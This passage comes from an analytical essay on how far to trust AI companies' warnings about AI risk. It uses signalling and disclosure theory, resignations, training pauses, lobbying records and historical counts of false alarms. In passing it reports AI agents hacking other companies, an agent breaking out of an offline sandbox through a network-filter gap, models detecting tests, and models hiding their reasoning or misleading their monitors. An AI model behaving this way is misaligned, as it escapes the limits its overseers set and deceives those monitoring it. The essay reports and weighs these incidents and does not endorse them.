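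In this model, the expert gains nothing from the bias. The government knows b and allows for it, so its response is right on average, but both sides lose because the messages are less precise. The expert would do better to find a way to be believed, perhaps by doing something that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief. In reality, some listeners may be credulous, and exaggeration works on them.

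Cynicism can also sustain itself. Jain and Roy point out that there is always an equilibrium in which the expert's messages are uninformative and the listener learns nothing. If the listener ignores every message, the expert has no reason to choose words carefully, so ignoring them becomes sensible. A public that treated everything AI companies say about risk as marketing could end up in this position even if the companies' bias were small enough for useful communication.

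Real people seem to be more honest than the model predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies in which speakers revealed less as their interests diverged from the listeners', but often more than they would in the model's most informative equilibrium. Economists have explained this partly by a dislike of lying, which Kartik adds to the theory in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*.

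Hasani Balyani and colleagues also had eight language models play the expert. The models mostly gave the true number plus their own bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. Asking the models to maximise their own payoff made little difference.

The assumption that the listener knows the size and direction of the bias fits AI companies worst. Blume and colleagues describe a variant by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener isn't sure whether the sender is biased upwards. An unbiased sender can then report low values exactly, presumably because a sender who wants a strong response wouldn't want to seem to have seen little danger. High values can still be reported only imprecisely, because an exaggerator would want to report them too.

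A speaker's bias can also change over time. Jain and Roy consider a regional manager who gains from running a larger division. The manager becomes less believable about local conditions when demand forecasts are good, because the manager then wants to expand by even more than headquarters does. An AI company's bias may similarly change in the months before a share sale. Listeners should adjust for that if they can work out the direction of the change.

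### Evidence that listeners can check

When listeners can check what speakers present, speakers cannot exaggerate in the same way, but they can still leave things out. Milgrom studied a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman reached the same result, which doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill because the buyer's suspicion is enough to bring about disclosure.

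Suppose five AI companies all want to look safe. Each has run the same safety test, their scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (5 being the safest), and everyone knows that all five have results. If they all stay silent, the public assumes each scored the average, which is 3. The companies with 4 and 5 then gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies falls to 2, so the company with 3 publishes. The average falls again to 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes. Only the company with 1 is still silent, and the public can work out its score.

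A speaker who wants to alarm people, by contrast, has a reason to leave out reassuring details. If a campaign group has run a test and tells the public only that the results "raise concerns", the results were probably milder than the phrase suggests, because the group would have published frightening numbers.

This logic fails when listeners do not know what information the speaker has. Milgrom mentioned the problem but did not explore it. Dye (1985) took it up in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asking why managers withhold forecasts they could safely release. If managers sometimes have no information, those with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

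Suppose each company in the example has only an even chance of having run the test, each score is equally likely, and outsiders can't tell who ran it. A silent company may have a bad score or no score at all. The public should treat silence as a score of about 2.6, the average across both possibilities. A company that scored 3 still publishes, but one that scored 1 or 2 is better off saying nothing.

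Outsiders rarely have a full list of the tests an AI company has run, so they can infer little from its silence. If an outside auditor could confirm that a particular test took place, the company would again face some pressure to publish the result.

Companies can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Dye distinguishes proprietary information, whose release could alter a firm's future earnings, from information that would only change its share price. The redacted appendix in Anthropic's risk report might contain bad news, a trade secret or instructions useful to hackers. A reader who assumes the worst is probably overreacting, though redactions can also protect a company's reputation.

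Selective reporting can mislead even when every published fact is true. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 tests whose results scatter evenly between 0 (harmless) and 1 (alarming), and publishes only the three most alarming. On average these will be about 0.86, 0.90 and 0.95, though the typical result is 0.5. Readers will be badly misled if they take the three as ordinary tests, but they can allow for the selection if they know that 20 were run.

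Favaro and Clark say in a footnote that the models did far worse when the human had made a strong move. Without that footnote, their main result would have looked like a general comparison between Claude and Anthropic's staff.

### Statements against interest

Courts have long dealt with self-interested testimony. They normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, but US federal law makes an exception for statements against interest. The rule, reprinted with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), admits a statement that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it, because it was so contrary to their financial interest or exposed them to liability. It also requires corroboration in some criminal cases. According to the New Jersey Courts, the federal exception applies only if the speaker is unavailable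 to testify, while the state's own rule does not require this and also covers statements against a person's "social interest".

A statement against interest is strong evidence because people rarely make one falsely. Suppose a company admits to a serious failure 30% of the time when one has happened and 1% of the time when none has. The likelihood ratio is 30, so an admission should raise a listener's probability that the failure happened from 5% to about 61%, even though the company usually hides its failures.

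*Williamson* concerned a statement that was only partly against interest. Police found cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted that he was transporting it but said that it belonged to Williamson. In an opinion reproduced on FindLaw, the Court reasoned that incriminating oneself does not make the other parts of a confession more credible, and that one of the best ways to lie is "to mix falsehood with truth".

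The claims in Favaro and Clark's essay also need to be judged separately. Their admission that today's models are sometimes misaligned could put off customers, so it deserves some extra weight as evidence. Their claim that pausing alone would achieve little is very convenient for Anthropic. It may well be true, but the admission doesn't make it more credible.

The legal test only assesses sincerity. This limitation matters little when the speaker is describing something they observed. OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had hacked other companies could have harmed the company, and OpenAI was in a position to know what had happened. An employee's sincere forecast of human extinction could still be wrong, because nobody has observed the event and the forecast depends on the employee's judgement.

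The hardest part is deciding whether a warning serves an AI company's interests, since the same warning can attract investors and lead to lawsuits. This is usually easier to judge for a particular claim than for the company as a whole. A company that says "Advanced AI could one day threaten humanity" makes its product sound impressive without committing itself to anything. If it says "The model we sell today leaked a customer's files last month," it admits harming a particular customer and could be sued for it. That admission is against the company's interest, whatever one thinks of its overall strategy.

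If it remains unclear which way the incentive points, the listener can average over the possibilities. Suppose a company is equally likely to be the ready warner from earlier, who warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not, or a reluctant one, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01. The chance of hearing a warning is then 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.305 if it is not. That likelihood ratio of just under 2 should raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 5% to about 9%. The result is much closer to the 7% for a ready warner than to the 61% for a reluctant one, because ready warners produce nearly all of the false alarms. A listener who can't rule out an incentive to exaggerate therefore shouldn't give a warning much extra weight for seeming to go against the company's interest.

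### Warnings that share a source

Several weak warnings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Warnings are independent if, once a listener knows whether the danger is real, hearing one person's warning doesn't change how likely they think the next person is to warn. The likelihood ratios of independent warnings multiply, so ten warnings with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 58. That is enough to raise a listener's probability that the danger is real from 5% to 75%.

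Colleagues are rarely independent in this sense. Suppose ten employees of one company have all read the same internal report. The report is alarming with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. Each employee decides separately whether to warn the public, and does so with probability 0.9 after an alarming report and 0.2 after a reassuring one.

| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
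|---|---|---|
| One warning | 1.6 | 8% |
| Ten warnings from people who read the same report | 2.0 | 10% |
| Ten equally good warnings from independent people | 99 | 84% |

Ten warnings make it almost certain that the report was alarming, but the report is only twice as likely to be alarming if the danger is real as if it isn't. However many employees warn, their warnings together can at most double the odds that the danger is real. If the listener could read the report, the ten warnings would add no further evidence.

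Colleagues also hold the same shares and have the same managers and friends, so they may share a bias as well as a source of information. The many Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI presumably work on many different projects, so each signature adds some independent evidence. But the hundredth signature from the same company adds much less than the first. The same is true of people who dismiss the danger, if they invest in the same companies and repeat the same few arguments.

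Press coverage makes the problem worse. Ten articles about Favaro and Clark's essay still count as one warning. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a related point in his work on how laypeople can choose between experts. If followers believe whatever their leader believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the leader's word.

Surveys of experts have a milder version of this weakness. If the errors in n people's estimates have a pairwise correlation of r, their average estimate is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. For ten people and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. With a correlation of 0.1, the average from the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the extinction question in the 2023 survey would be only as accurate as the average of about ten independent estimates. Nobody knows the true correlation, but researchers who read the same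 papers and attend the same conferences probably make some of the same mistakes.

Agreement between speakers counts for more when they have separate evidence and conflicting interests. For example, a matching account of the July hacking incident from one of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into is stronger evidence than ten more accounts from OpenAI's staff, because that company has its own computer logs and its own lawyers.

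## What resignations, pauses and continued building show about sincerity

A biased speaker can back a warning with a costly signal, an act that would demand too great a sacrifice from someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. Some researchers have given up money to warn about AI, and companies have paused work on their best models. But the companies have also kept building, which many people take as proof that they don't mean what they say.

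### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can see applicants' schooling but not their productivity. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less productive one 1. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but productive people find it easier, so each unit costs them 0.5 and the others 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else.

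Suppose employers require 1.5 units of education. A less productive worker would give up 1.5 to gain 1 in wages, and so doesn't get the diploma. A productive worker gives up only 0.75 for the same gain, and so does get it. Employers can then tell from the diploma who is productive. If they required only 0.8 units, everyone would get the diploma and employers couldn't tell the two groups apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates them.

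An expensive act is therefore evidence of sincerity only if it would cost non-believers more than they gain from it and still be worthwhile for believers. In Spence's model the two groups face different costs, but with AI warnings they more often differ in what they gain. Suppose a researcher who resigns loses $2 million in shares and gets attention and new work worth $0.5 million. A non-believer ends up $1.5 million worse off. A believer who would pay $3 million to stop contributing to the danger and speak freely about it ends up $1.5 million better off. If the attention and new work were worth $2.5 million, both would resign, so resigning wouldn't show which of them believed the warning.

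### Three resignations

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Hinton was 75 and already famous, so he probably gave up little by leaving a job that many people his age would have retired from anyway. But he would be unlikely to spend his retirement warning that his life's work might kill everyone if he didn't believe it.

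Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is a clearer test. Alexander reports that he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Someone leaving for an ordinary reason would have signed, because refusing gained him only the freedom to criticise OpenAI. The company later said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but the strength of the signal depends on what he expected to lose when he decided. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, so he has a professional stake in AI being seen as dangerous, but few people would risk $2 million for the chance of a nonprofit salary.

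Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in a seven-post thread, which *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports had 169 million views within five days. Coxon said in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. They would have vested in November, when the company went public, and Alexander thinks they were probably worth millions.

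Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he still holds OpenAI equity. If the sales argument is right and talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies, his warning could have made him richer. This seems an unlikely motive, since he said that OpenAI was irresponsible too, and he could have kept both sets of shares by waiting two months to say the same things. He also gained fame, though he could hardly have counted on 169 million views.

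His short tenure is a better reason for doubt. Four months is not long to learn how a company makes its decisions, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would later mean "you have to cut corners". He pointed to the year's hacking incidents and to models that detect when they are being tested, but other people had already reported both, and he revealed no hidden wrongdoing.

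Coxon was better placed to report what his colleagues thought. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was not a marketing stunt. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to paddo, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". A company about to sell shares has little reason to admit that it lacks a plan, so Hubinger's reply is good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is sincere.

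A resignation is much weaker evidence that a fear is accurate than that it is sincere. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning even if there is no danger. The chance that at least one does so is over 99%. If a real danger tripled each person's chance, at least one such resignation would still be almost certain, so the news that somebody resigned should barely change anyone's mind about the danger. The number of resignations is more informative, because this company should expect about 5 if there is no danger and 15 if there is. Friends who leave together count for less than people who decide separately.

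Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon were also mainly making forecasts about systems that did not exist yet, rather than reporting something they had seen. Their sacrifices show only that they took those forecasts seriously.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in the late summer of 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent that was supposed to work from an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts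 to break the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives October 1 as the end of the pause.

OpenAI lost up to eleven days of work on its best models in the September pause. It also abandoned the affected run, even though the training already penalised such escapes. But *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, notes that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers kept running, so the pause did not interrupt sales.

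OpenAI also had a lot to gain from pausing. Its agents had already hacked other companies in July, and another attack could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. A company that thought talk of extinction was nonsense would probably have paused too. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI takes escaping agents seriously, but they are weak evidence that its leaders fear for humanity. Starting a fresh run is slightly better evidence, because a company worried only about the leak could have repaired the filter and continued the old run.

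Anthropic disclosed three escapes of its own after reviewing more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests. 北京商报 reports that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and suspended non-essential training. Taking engineers off products in the months before a share sale is a real sacrifice, though reliable products also sell better.

### A withdrawn promise

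Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires of itself as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed it to pause if it could not put them in place, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". The new policy promises transparency and safety efforts that match those of rivals, but Fortune (2026) judged that it left Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules.

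Anthropic's decision to drop its promise shows that the promise was a weaker signal than it seemed. A promise requires a sacrifice only if the speaker has to keep it, and Anthropic could withdraw this one just as it was becoming likely to matter. The same applies to Amodei's more recent assurance, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. The decision does not show that Anthropic stopped believing in the danger, because a company that was terrified but thought pausing alone was useless would also drop the promise, just as one that no longer worried would.

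Some of Anthropic's sacrifices have also brought rewards. In early 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demands over the military use of Claude and lost government business as a result. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* cites an Axios report that the company's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. Anthropic may not have expected that, but a company that has seen it happen can expect it again, so a similar refusal would now be weaker evidence of sincerity.

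### Staff who doubt that the models can be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models. The story draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Some thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

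Anonymous sources risk less than Coxon did, and readers can't check what shares they hold. "Too powerful to release" is also the kind of claim we would expect if the sales argument were right. But a story about uncontrollable models, published five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, seems unlikely to please investors who expect the company to sell those models. The more specific claims, about failed containment and invented reasoning, deserve more weight than the general alarm because they are embarrassing and concern things that staff could observe.

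Both companies answered Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. An outsider can't tell how long the delay was or whether Anthropic would have needed it anyway.

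### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Most of these employees still go to work every day, as do the executives who warn about extinction. Many people conclude that the warnings can't be sincere. The argument has four premises:

1. The heads of AI companies say that AI might kill everyone.
2. If they believed this, they would also believe that their own work makes it more likely.
3. Anyone who believed that about their own work would stop.
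4. They have not stopped.

If all four are true, the heads of the companies don't believe what they say. The fourth is plainly true, apart from pauses of a few weeks.

AI developers' warnings are only part of what they say about risk. Amodei, for example, rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small. Someone with that view can fear carelessly built AI and still build AI.

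The third premise is too strong. People often do things they think are wrong or dangerous, especially when the work is fascinating and makes them rich. Coxon left, but Hubinger stayed despite agreeing with Coxon about the danger. This is an uncomfortable defence of the companies' sincerity, because it implies that they may be reckless.

There is also evidence that Amodei held these beliefs before he had a company to promote. Alexander found a 62-page record of a discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about them. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Neither episode shows what Amodei believes now that he runs a company worth over a trillion dollars, but he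 did not invent his fear of superintelligence or his worry about an arms race for the share sale.

### The race reply

The companies mainly dispute the second premise, saying that if one careful developer stops, the others carry on, so the danger stays the same or grows. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for two companies, A and B.

| Who builds | Chance of disaster | A's profit |
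|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 0 |
| Only A | 12% | 100 |
| Only B | 22% | 0 |
| Both | 20% | 50 |

Suppose AI developer A cares only about preventing disaster. If rival developer B builds, A should build too, because its more careful work lowers the risk of disaster from 22% to 20%. If B stops, A should also stop, because that lowers the risk from 12% to 2%. If A instead cares only about profit, it should build whether or not B does. A would therefore build under either motive as long as B does, so its continued building cannot show which motive it has.

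The reply depends on the small difference between 20% and 22%. If A's participation makes B hurry, the risk with both building might be 25%, and a company that cared only about safety should then stop, even alone. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks the example Anthropic sets for its rivals outweighs this. Nobody has measured either effect. An agreement to stop would also be fragile, because a profit-seeker in the table does best by building after B has stopped. *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* quotes Favaro and Clark making this point in June: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

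A company that cared only about money would give the same reply, because it is respectable and requires no sacrifice. But the two versions of A should disagree about a binding rule that stops both companies. The rule would cut the risk from 20% to 2%, which the cautious version wants, but cost the profit-seeker 50. Companies that give the race reply sincerely should therefore support binding rules on everyone, including themselves.

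Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second needs agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs agreement with authoritarian governments. The first step fits Spence's model quite well, because a company that was secretly breaking its own rules would lose much more by letting inspectors in than one that was following them. In November, Amodei went further and outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

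However, Amodei's November essay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great. In June, Favaro and Clark had written that slowing the technology down "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible (quoted in Internet Governance Project, *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, 2026), and that Anthropic expected to join a verified pause. The two positions are compatible if Amodei is rejecting only a complete halt, but his essay also rejects "pausing".

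Critics say that Anthropic's lobbying is more revealing than its essays. A forum post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses the company of trying to weaken or kill strong rules in California, New York and the European Union, for instance by opposing an independent agency and opposing enforcement before harm occurs. If that is accurate, its opposition to early enforcement is hard to reconcile with a fear of extinction, since no regulator could act afterwards. But Anthropic ended up speaking in favour of California's Senate Bill 1047, which a company set on killing the bill would not have done.

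OpenAI does worse on this test. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important, but by 2025 the company was warning that regulation would weaken America's competitive edge over China, according to ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, so it has a reason to choose unflattering examples, but Altman's testimony is public. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the race "might not have escalated" if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. That is a good answer to any company that says its rivals forced it to race.

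Even support for binding rules can be selfish. Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives' manifestos, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company, Anthropic, was winning. A rule that slowed everyone equally might preserve its lead. A limit on how capable a model may be restrains the leader first, while an expensive licence mostly hurts newcomers. Support for a capability limit is therefore the better sign of sincerity, at least from a company in the lead.

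### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The introduction says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, so the complaint is mainly that Anthropic claims to be different, rather than that it is more dangerous than OpenAI.

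*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The founder of PauseAI, which wants AI development halted, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. The signatories share a judgement about Anthropic's conduct, but their views on AI differ so much that we can't assume they agree it is likely to escape control.

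*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges that the Center for AI Safety made against Anthropic: it presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anyone can check the first two against public documents, so the statement's thousand signatures add little to them. The statement overreaches in saying that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, since Kaplan publicly explained the February change at the time. The lobbying charge depends on whether Anthropic's amendments would have improved or gutted the bills, which its supporters and critics still dispute.

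Amodei's November essay gives Anthropic's answer to the main charge against it. He says the company aims to prove that an AI developer can act responsibly, so that competitors copy it, and denies that its strategy is to outrun less careful developers. He also says that Anthropic has made many mistakes, and that it has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The restricted release of its model Claude Mythos might be an example of this. His defense answers the accusation of hypocrisy better than the accusation of danger, because a company can set a good example and still bring self-improving AI closer.

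The signatories have motives too. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded another, xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models and would suffer if safety rules restricted them. Heads of campaign groups need donors and attention, and the day before the largest share sale in history was a good time to attract both. Signing took only an online form, so for most signatories it was a much smaller sacrifice than Coxon's resignation. The Fields medallists Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford had nothing obvious to gain, but as mathematicians outside Anthropic they also had no special knowledge of how it trains its models.

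## How often past technology warnings proved true

Even a sincere warning can be wrong, so a listener needs some idea of how often warnings turn out to be right. Researchers who counted past warnings found that 5%, 42% or 100% of them were false, depending on the count. The results differ this much mainly because the researchers chose their cases differently and disagreed about what to call false.

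### Mazur's 31 health warnings

The most useful count is in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), in which the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971. He took them from a 1977 casebook by Edward Lawless. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and chose 45 for detailed study. Mazur's sample included DDT, thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays, oral contraceptives and the storage of radioactive waste, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

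Mazur chose old cases because he thought scientists usually come to agree about an alleged hazard, given enough time. By 2004, the accepted verdict on many of the cases had changed since Lawless wrote about them, so a verdict reached within a few years of a warning may not last. Mazur also knew that some critics would call any verdict political, since experts often disagree along ideological lines. Thirty more years of research leaves less room for such disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

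Of 31 past technology warnings examined in one book, 18 (58%) were judged true and 13 (42%) false, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in *Resources* magazine.

Mazur then looked for features that people could have noticed when each warning first appeared. The clearest was the warning's source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. Warnings that sources or journalists had pushed especially hard were true about as often as the others.

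An invented example shows how much the source might matter. Suppose scientists issued 16 of the 31 warnings and 13 of those (81%) were true, compared with 5 of the other 15 (33%), which is consistent with Mazur's totals. Scientists would then have issued 13 of the 18 true warnings (72%) and 3 of the 13 false ones (23%), a likelihood ratio of about 3. Learning that a warning came from a scientist would raise a listener's probability that it is true from 5% to about 14%, which is helpful but far from decisive.

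The real effect may be smaller. If Mazur had misjudged just three cases in this example, so that 11 of the scientists' warnings and 6 of the others were true, the scientists would no longer be right twice as often. His test is also slightly circular, because he used scientific consensus to decide which warnings were true, and scientists at recognised institutions help form that consensus.

Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, perhaps the most influential in the sample, had neither of the promising features. According to Resources, Carson had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist and a citizen. Her book *Silent Spring* also followed two other recent public alarms, a true one about the drug thalidomide and a false one about cranberries treated with a weedkiller. Anyone who used Mazur's rules to dismiss her warning would have missed a real danger to wildlife.

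Mazur also considered the biases of each warning's main "sponsors", the people who promoted it. Resources reports his results for source, isolation and hype, but not for sponsors' bias. The comparison by source is a poor substitute because a scientist may want grants or fame, and an advocate may have nothing to gain. The better record of scientific sources therefore does not show that disinterested people were right more often. Those sources may have done better because people who had done the research knew more.

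### 88 complaints of needless regulation

The second count came from a debate about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious suspected danger before they have proof. Critics say the principle leads to a lot of pointless regulation. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 of the critics' examples from the literature and interviews with experts, then checked each one against later evidence.

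They called a case a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions:

1. Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. On the scale they used, high confidence starts at 67%.

Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as measures, but a decision to study the risk further does not. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, list all 88 with their categories:

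| Category | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard exists, and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Nobody regulated the activity | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critics considered one harm and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
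| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Both conditions are met | Saccharin |

Some of these labels favour the people who gave the warnings. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. A US government research programme concluded in 1996 that most forest ecosystems were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. This was enough for Hansen and Tickner to call the risk real. Their category requires only a hazard and some exposure to it, so it can include warnings that greatly overstated the harm, which are usually better described as false alarms.

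The label "unregulated alarm" also includes some warnings that were wrong. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and ten of the 1998 study's authors later withdrew their support for its findings. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case does not count as a false positive, even though many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated.

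Another warning, which critics listed among the greatest unfounded health scares of its time, seems to have led to sensible regulation. In the late 1970s, American regulators learned that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing substances in the body. They didn't ban nitrites, because nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead, they lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of detectable levels of the suspect substances.

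### The four accepted false positives

Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and the United States required a warning label on it from 1977 until scientists concluded that the mechanism that causes cancer in rats does not apply to humans. The sweetener's makers had an obvious interest in clearing it.

Regulators held back food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and pests. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization reviewed the evidence in 1981 and found irradiated food safe to eat at the usual doses.

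The remaining two cases hardly concern technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin the harvest again. The blight came back but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

The fourth case is the swine flu programme of 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people, a fifth of the population, received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal.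 The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the rest. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

Hansen and Tickner argue that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. The figures they give support this. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. On money alone, the programme was worth its budget if the chance of another such pandemic was above about 3.5%, or 7% if vaccination would have prevented only half of the loss. (The lawsuits that followed roughly doubled the programme's direct cost.)

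But it would probably have been better to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, as one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested. Officials worried that distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. A British experiment also gave some reason to wait. Researchers exposed six volunteers to the virus, and four developed only minor symptoms.

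### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false positives but objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". He said they had treated regulators' cautious upper-limit assumptions as true values and accepted statistical associations between an exposure and a disease as proof of causation. They had also counted some risks as real partly because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure. Such rules can make a nonexistent danger look real, which might be why Hansen and colleagues found so few false positives.

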